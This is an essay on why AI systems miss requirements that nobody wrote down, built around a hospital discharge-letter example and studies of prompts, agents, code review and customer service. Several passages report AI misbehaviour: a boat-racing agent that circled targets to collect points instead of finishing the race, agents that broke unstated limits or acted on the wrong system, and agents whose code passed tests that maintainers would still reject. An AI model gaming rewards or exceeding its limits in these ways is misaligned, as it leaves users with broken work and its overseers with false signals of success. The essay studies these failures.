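Suppose a developer wants to build an assistant that drafts hospital discharge letters, which tell a patient's GP what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The figures in this example are invented.

The developer first defines the task by the result it should produce. For a discharge letter, the GP should know which medicines changed, why, and what remains to be done, and the patient should not have to wait for the letter before going home. This is a better definition than "Summarise the admission accurately", which describes only a document. The measure of success should match the intended result, so the developer might count a letter as a success if the doctor signs it after less than two minutes of editing and a reviewer finds no mistake in the medicines.

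The domain assumptions come next. The record must be complete when the doctor asks for a draft, the medicines on the screen must match those in the patient's bag, a computer must be free, and the doctor must read the draft before signing it. Writing these down takes an afternoon and needs no software.

The developer then follows the junior doctors who currently write the letters through 20 discharges, covering a night and a weekend, and asks about each pause as it happens. One doctor rings the pharmacist about a dose. Another notices that a blood result has not come back and decides who will follow it up. A third leaves out something the patient asked the hospital to keep private. None of this is in the job description for writing a letter, but somebody would still have to do it if an assistant handled only the text.

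Each assumption and each extra duty gets the cheapest test that will work in the place itself.

| What has to hold | Test on the wards | Invented result | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | Run silently on 200 live discharges and compare the drafts with the signed letters | 44 signed letters (22%) contain a fact missing from the record | Show the gaps as questions to the doctor |
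| The medicines match the bag | Compare 100 drafts with the pharmacy's list | 9 differ | Take the medicines from the pharmacy's system |
| A computer is free | Count free computers at ten busy times | None free on four occasions | Let doctors open the draft on a ward tablet |
| Doctors check the draft | Give doctors 30 mock letters about fictional patients, each with one wrong dose | They miss 8 | Ask the doctor to confirm each changed dose |
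| Somebody chases late results | Watch what happens to 20 unfinished tests | Nobody takes responsibility for 5 | Require a name beside each unfinished test |

After these changes, two wards try the assistant for four weeks. The log records each of their 400 discharges, including those where nobody opened the assistant, so that the developer can see where doctors stop using it. A doctor who declines a draft can tap one of a few reasons or type another. An independent reviewer checks a sample of declined drafts, because the doctor may have been right to decline them.

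Doctors use the draft for 150 of the 400 discharges (37.5 per cent). When they decline it, they most often say that writing the letter themselves is quicker, which could have many causes. Sorting the discharges by destination is more useful. Doctors used the draft for only six of the 60 patients who went to care homes (10 per cent), compared with 144 of the other 340 (42 per cent). The developer goes back to the ward and learns that care homes require a separate medicines chart, which the doctor has to fill in by hand with much of the same information.

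The revised assistant would also produce the chart, but on one ward only. If each ward sends 30 patients to care homes in the next four weeks, use for those patients might rise from 3 of the 30 to 12 on the changed ward, while use for its other patients and on the second ward stays the same. That would be good evidence that the chart was the missing requirement, though one enthusiastic doctor could produce the same pattern. If use rises for every kind of patient on both wards, doctors are probably just getting used to the assistant.

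The procedure would still miss rare events. If a complication arises in one discharge in 50, someone who watches 20 has a 33 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), and would need to watch 149 to have a 95 per cent chance. The pilot would include about eight such cases, but a doctor who did not notice the problem would sign the draft, and the log would record a success, so reviewers need to check accepted drafts too. The log does not cover GPs or patients, so the developer would have to ask them separately whether the letters were useful.

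The pilot would also miss changes that appear only after it ends. Once a letter takes two minutes, managers might expect it earlier in the morning, before the last blood results are back, and the drafts would then have more gaps than they did in silent running. Junior doctors who no longer piece the case together might become worse at spotting a wrong dose. The developer could keep the notes from the first 20 discharges, follow another 20 a year later and look for work that the doctors have started or stopped doing.

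## Whether more capable AI models work out hidden requirements for themselves

The developer of the discharge-letter assistant had to find each missing requirement by watching doctors, running tests and sorting refusals. A conventional program needs this work because it does only what its instructions cover. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and often do sensible things that nobody told them to do. If they keep improving, developers might leave most requirements unstated, as a manager does with an experienced colleague.

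People who expect more capable models to work out hidden requirements can point to ordinary use. Someone who wants a birthday message from a chatbot does not have to specify that it should be friendly, and if it is too long they can ask for a shorter one. General chatbots have passed a billion users, hardly any of whom write specifications. Sceptics reply that friendly birthday messages are common on the internet, while many of the facts that earlier systems missed were specific to one workplace. No training text recorded that nurses in a particular Thai clinic photographed eyes in a dark room. On this view, a more capable model is better at predicting what people usually want but has no more information about any one workplace.

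Both sides accept that instructions leave things out, but they disagree about how much of the missing information is general knowledge that a model already has. When the information is local, the question is whether the model can find it by looking around or asking.

### Why no written objective is complete

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the rules developers use to score an AI system's behaviour during training. A complete contingent contract would state what a person receives for every action in every possible situation, so nobody would have to interpret it. A perfect reward function would likewise correctly score everything a system might do.

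They give the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The agreement looks complete, but the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither party expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. Adding those two exceptions would still leave out a closed road or a strike. Even if only 20 yes-or-no circumstances could affect the deal, they could combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). General rules cover many combinations at once, so the contract does not need a million clauses, but somebody has to notice the combinations in which a rule gives the wrong answer.

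Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why people write incomplete contracts, and find a counterpart in AI for most of them. Drafters overlook some things, and thinking harder does not seem worth the effort. Drafters cannot describe some conditions clearly, and courts cannot check others, much as developers cannot turn some aims into a reward that a system can learn from. People also leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and to renegotiate. A developer who releases an early version and revises it is doing the same, and may have no choice if the new tool will change the work.

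In a boat-racing video game, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored, which was an incomplete reward. The system learnt to circle targets collecting points without finishing the race. In the Zave–Jackson formula, the developers had made a false domain assumption (K), that a higher score meant a better race.

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. A court can decide that peas must be edible even if the contract doesn't mention rot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers build AI that could fill gaps in a similar way, and language models have since learnt a great deal about custom from text. But implied terms reflect what people generally expect, so a buyer who wants something unusual, such as delivery to the back gate before six, has to say so. The comparison therefore suggests that more capable models are likely to work out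 common requirements for themselves, but not local ones.

### How often models guess what a prompt leaves out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. The study used 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, might be expected to warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten, and every requirement was stated equally often across the prompts. Software checked the answers, using a language model where judgement was needed, and its results matched people's judgements 95.6 per cent of the time.

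In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. They did best on formatting (70.7 per cent), where conventions vary little, and worst (22.9 per cent) on requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as the weather warning. The one model that reasoned at length before answering, o3-mini, met 44.7 per cent of the unstated requirements.

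The guesses were also unstable. Rewording the prompt changed a model's success on a requirement more than twice as much when the requirement was unstated. When a model was replaced with its next version, success fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost double the share of stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim. A developer who had relied on it to do so could have ended up with a worse product without changing anything.

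Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because models followed each one less reliably as the list grew, and performance fell by as much as 19 per cent. Yang and colleagues did better by testing which requirements a model already met and using the results to decide what to state and how, which raised accuracy by 4.8 per cent on average.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so 41.1 per cent is not an estimate for current ones. The chosen requirements probably made the task easier than real work. GPT-4o suggested many of them and extracted the rest from existing prompts, and then people picked the ones they thought important. A requirement that a language model can name when asked is likely to be easier to guess than one that depends on a particular office. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so some of the failures suggest that a model can name a requirement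 when asked and still not apply it unprompted.

### Limits that agents do not ask about

Readers can correct a bad draft, but an AI agent, a model that carries out steps with software tools, may delete a file before anyone notices the mistake. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone errands. In one, a user wanted to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they could wear one each and listen to a podcast. Connecting them was easy, but each listener would then hear only half of the stereo sound, and one half would be much louder because the phone's settings favoured one ear. A thoughtful friend would have switched to mono and evened out the volume.

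The agents could find this out by checking the settings, but they could not ask the user anything. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the errands. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied 156 partly failed attempts in which the necessary information had been available, and found that agents often acted without looking around first. Newer models were not steadily better, as GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent, GPT-5.1 20.5 per cent and GPT-5.2 33.7 per cent. These scores understate how the models would do on everyday errands, since the researchers discarded every errand that all the leading models could complete. Newer models have since overtaken all 16 models tested.

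*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October and separated the kinds of gap in the instructions. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a folder. Each task had one complete instruction and six other versions in which the goal, the background information or the limits on the agent's actions were either ambiguous or missing. Five models tried every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs. To succeed, an agent had to finish the task and respect all the limits in the complete instruction, even if its own version did not mention them.

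| Instruction | Finished the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that were not told the limits finished the task as often as agents given the complete instruction, but none of their runs counted as a success. This is partly because the researchers removed a rule and then marked agents down for breaking it, which a person might have done too. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models' judgement. But the test imitates a hidden requirement well, because the owner of a real system also judges it by conditions that nobody wrote down.

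The agents' questions are more informative. The agents could stop and ask for information, although nobody answered. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instruction. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent asks in 20 per cent of runs, all of which would otherwise fail, and that it succeeds 75 per cent of the time with complete instructions. Answers would then raise its success rate by 15 percentage points (0.20 × 75). By this estimate, answers in the actual runs would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the limits were missing.

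An agent that does not know what to produce can tell that something is missing, but one that does not know a folder is off limits has no reason to ask, because the task looks complete. Penda's clinicians had a similar blind spot when they did not press the advice button in cases that looked familiar. Better reasoning alone would not remove the problem. A stronger model would have to suspect limits that nothing in the task suggests, and it would then also ask many needless questions.

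Developers can still influence how often agents ask questions. The harness affected this more than the model did. In one harness, agents asked a question in 26.6 per cent of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three.

Agents that guess can also cause damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 families of system administration tasks, all based on real incidents. When the instruction did not make clear which system to act on, agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that an action could do widespread harm had only a weak effect on their behaviour.

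### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software is a good place to compare a written objective with what people want, because the same piece of work can be judged against both. Many open-source projects have automated tests that check part of what the code must do, and maintainers, either volunteers or employees, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project.

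METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a small comparison of automated test results and human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged none of them ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the tasks.

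In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68 per cent of those. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34 per cent became 50 per cent. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the tests. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed.

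Some of those changes did not follow the project's standards or were clumsily written. Good style is a hidden requirement if the task description does not mention it. Other changes did not solve the problem or broke something else. The tests had missed these failures at the stated task, and a more capable model should make fewer of them.

METR also warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models could do, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes, which suggests that unwritten standards vary between reviewers or over time. If so, no contributor could meet all of them by guessing.

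Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this may happen with tests taken from real projects, because they were written to check one particular change. An agent with a working solution can then fail for not guessing a detail that the description never mentioned.

More recent tests try to score the unwritten standards directly. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers helped build its benchmark, with about 40 hours of work on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that solutions are graded on both hidden tests and a list of criteria that includes the project's conventions. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, down from 54.6 on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored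 42.8 per cent, down from 53.3.

These scores are weighted totals of the criteria, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge, so they can't be compared with METR's figures to measure progress. Cognition says it has learned from customers' work that models struggle to respect unstated constraints. Cognition sells a coding agent and designed the new version of the test to be hard, but its claim is consistent with the other tests.

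A merged change can still have faults that the reviewer missed. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change would need a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents, though the two groups may have worked on different kinds of change. If, for illustration, 10 per cent of the human changes needed fixing, about 15 per cent of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the change also wrote the fix in 69.6 per cent of cases, but somebody or something first had to notice the fault.

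Agents may leave such things out partly because of how developers train and instruct them. *TestJack* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, notes that an agent may recognise an implicit requirement and still skip it, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour the tests do not check. Developers also often tell agents to change as little as possible. If this is right, some of the missing work results from incomplete rewards, and more capable agents would still leave it out unless developers changed what they reward.

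### Knowledge that stays inside a company

Open-source projects publish their code and many of their arguments about it, so models may have seen their conventions in training. Private code is a better test of the sceptics' argument. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks built on private code licensed from businesses. The tasks, on matters such as billing and taxes, depended on each business's own rules. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result, completing 38.8 per cent of its attempts. Eight combinations of model and harness made 640 attempts in total, or 80 each if evenly divided, but repeating the same ten tasks gives little evidence about other tasks. Without a matching set of public tasks, nobody can tell whether private conventions or ordinary difficulty caused the failures.

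The same uncertainty affects a test of even newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models in the title led Epoch's general capability ranking, so a simple lack of ability is a less likely explanation for their falling short, although a strong model can still make plain mistakes.

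An agent with access to a company's files can follow conventions it never saw in training by reading the existing code and copying the pattern. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for unrecorded knowledge, which Ford's managers came to think they had neglected. In Rogelberg (2026), *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, describes AI as "only as good as the information you use to train it". He said Ford had not paid enough attention to the experience of engineers who had worked through many generations of cars.

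Ford hired the 350 experienced engineers over three years. Some had worked there before and others came from its suppliers, so the figure does not show how many people Ford replaced with AI and then rehired. The engineers train junior staff, reprogram AI tools that were working badly, and run compulsory weekly reviews to find faults in designs before they reach the factory. Polanyi's argument helps explain why the reviews might work better than a questionnaire. An engineer who cannot list everything that makes a part fail may still recognise a bad part in a drawing.

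Ford has since risen from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. The company credits a culture change that gave people a larger role, but it was also using AI to inspect cars, with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, so the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed. Ford still expects recalls to cost more than $1 billion this year, though its managers say these costs lag behind improvements in design. The case supports the claim that experienced people had knowledge the AI tools lacked. It is weaker evidence that a model could never acquire that knowledge, since Ford is using the engineers to improve the tools.

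### Why people use chatbots that guess imperfectly

General chatbots are the strongest counterexample to the idea that people ignore a system unless its designers have found the hidden requirements. Early chatbots were built around the questions a business expected customers to ask. General chatbots let people choose the task and add a requirement after they see what is missing. People also add missing details as they talk to one another, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites research that treats leaving things out as a common feature of human language.

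A system can be popular even when most of its first attempts are wrong, if users can correct it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a first draft satisfies 40 per cent of users and each correction satisfies half of those who are still unhappy. After two corrections, 85 per cent would be satisfied (1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), without any improvement in the first guess. The corrections also have to be quick, since few people would go through two rounds to save a minute.

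Users can correct a model in conversation only if they notice the fault. They can see that a message is too long, but they can't tell from a finished report that the agent opened a confidential file to write it, or from a travel plan that they needed a visa. Success in conversation is therefore weak evidence about how models handle requirements that leave no trace in the result.

User totals are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they count people instead of occasions of use. They show that people will use an AI model even if they have to spell out many of their wishes, provided it is easy to try and correct. But they don't show how many wishes the model can work out for itself.

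Programmers also use AI heavily despite imperfect results. METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 per cent in the first half of 2025, and began a new experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers declined to take part in the new experiment because they did not want to work without AI. The refusals probably make the measured benefit too low, since the keenest users are missing from the data. They are also good evidence that demand was high while maintainers were still finding fault with much of the code.

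Someone other than the AI tool's user may have to correct its work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Like the office workers who kept calendars up to date for their managers, reviewers did the work that made another person's software useful. A chart of how often programmers used the agents would not include the reviewers' time.

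### Customers who want a person

A company's customers are less able to correct its assistant than users of a general chatbot, because rewording a request may not get them what they want. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled about two thirds of customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and that customers were as satisfied as before. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people again. He said that it had given too much weight to cost, that quality had suffered, and that customers should always be able to reach a person.

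Klarna's first announcement reported how many chats the assistant took, a measure close to the containment rate that made telephone menus look better than they were. It did not show how many of those customers had wanted a person. Klarna later kept the assistant but added a way to bypass it, as one would expect if the assistant did most of the job but failed to meet one requirement. The company may have had other motives, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to make both decisions look wise. It also published no comparison of customers with and without the new option.

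A better model would probably reduce the number of customers who need help from an employee, and it could recognise when a customer wanted one. But it could not provide an employee unless the company had paid somebody to be available, so a better model alone could not meet this requirement.

Several companies that sell staffing services or workplace software have published surveys in which many managers say they regret replacing employees with AI or plan to rehire them. These companies gain if readers conclude that firms need more people or better planning. Readers also cannot tell from a manager's regret whether the system missed a requirement, cost too much or made mistakes. Such surveys are therefore poor evidence about the task, even when the percentages are large.

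California has now put the missing requirement into law. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies with revenue above $500 million will have 15 minutes to connect a customer to an employee or arrange a return call, and each breach can cost them up to $5,000. In the Zave–Jackson formula, the legislature has added a condition to R, so developers will have to change S to satisfy it and no longer need to find out whether customers would leave without it.

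The rule also changes the incentives that kept unpopular menus in place, though only for large firms. Its time limit is easy to check, but like any written objective it is incomplete, since a firm could connect customers within 15 minutes to a person who has no power to solve their problem. Suppliers are adjusting too. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, a customer-service software company, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Its clients therefore save money when they hand a customer to a person, while Zendesk earns more when its software finishes the conversation.

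### Where people want the machine to stop

Some requirements concern who does the work, and a model could know them perfectly and still be unable to meet them. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 860 Microsoft developers, who said in July 2025 where they did and did not want AI's help. They wanted it to take over the chores around their work but not the part they regarded as their craft. They based this distinction on their professional identity and who would be accountable, and kept to it even for tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle.

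Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to move the line. That is a reasonable reading of what the developers said, but they were stating preferences, and people who answer a survey may feel more strongly than those who ignore it. Of the two reasons, accountability seems likely to last longer. A developer can come to enjoy a different part of the job, but an employer still needs somebody to answer for a failure, as the interviewee at Schiphol pointed out about refuelling.

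A project can also need the agreement of people who will never use the system. In Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, a university employee describes trying to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft's Copilot about a staff training fund. The records for one faculty would soon have exceeded 35,000 rows a year, too many for the model to read at once, so the employee wrote a program that summarised them first. A model with a larger capacity might have made that program unnecessary.

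The employee found the rest harder. Colleagues worried about their jobs, one manager publicly questioned the employee's job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project must cost nothing and go through central approval. This is the employee's side of a dispute, and the managers might have described their actions as ordinary caution about unofficial software. Either way, the project needed their consent, and the employee revived it by taking it to academics in other faculties and a research centre.
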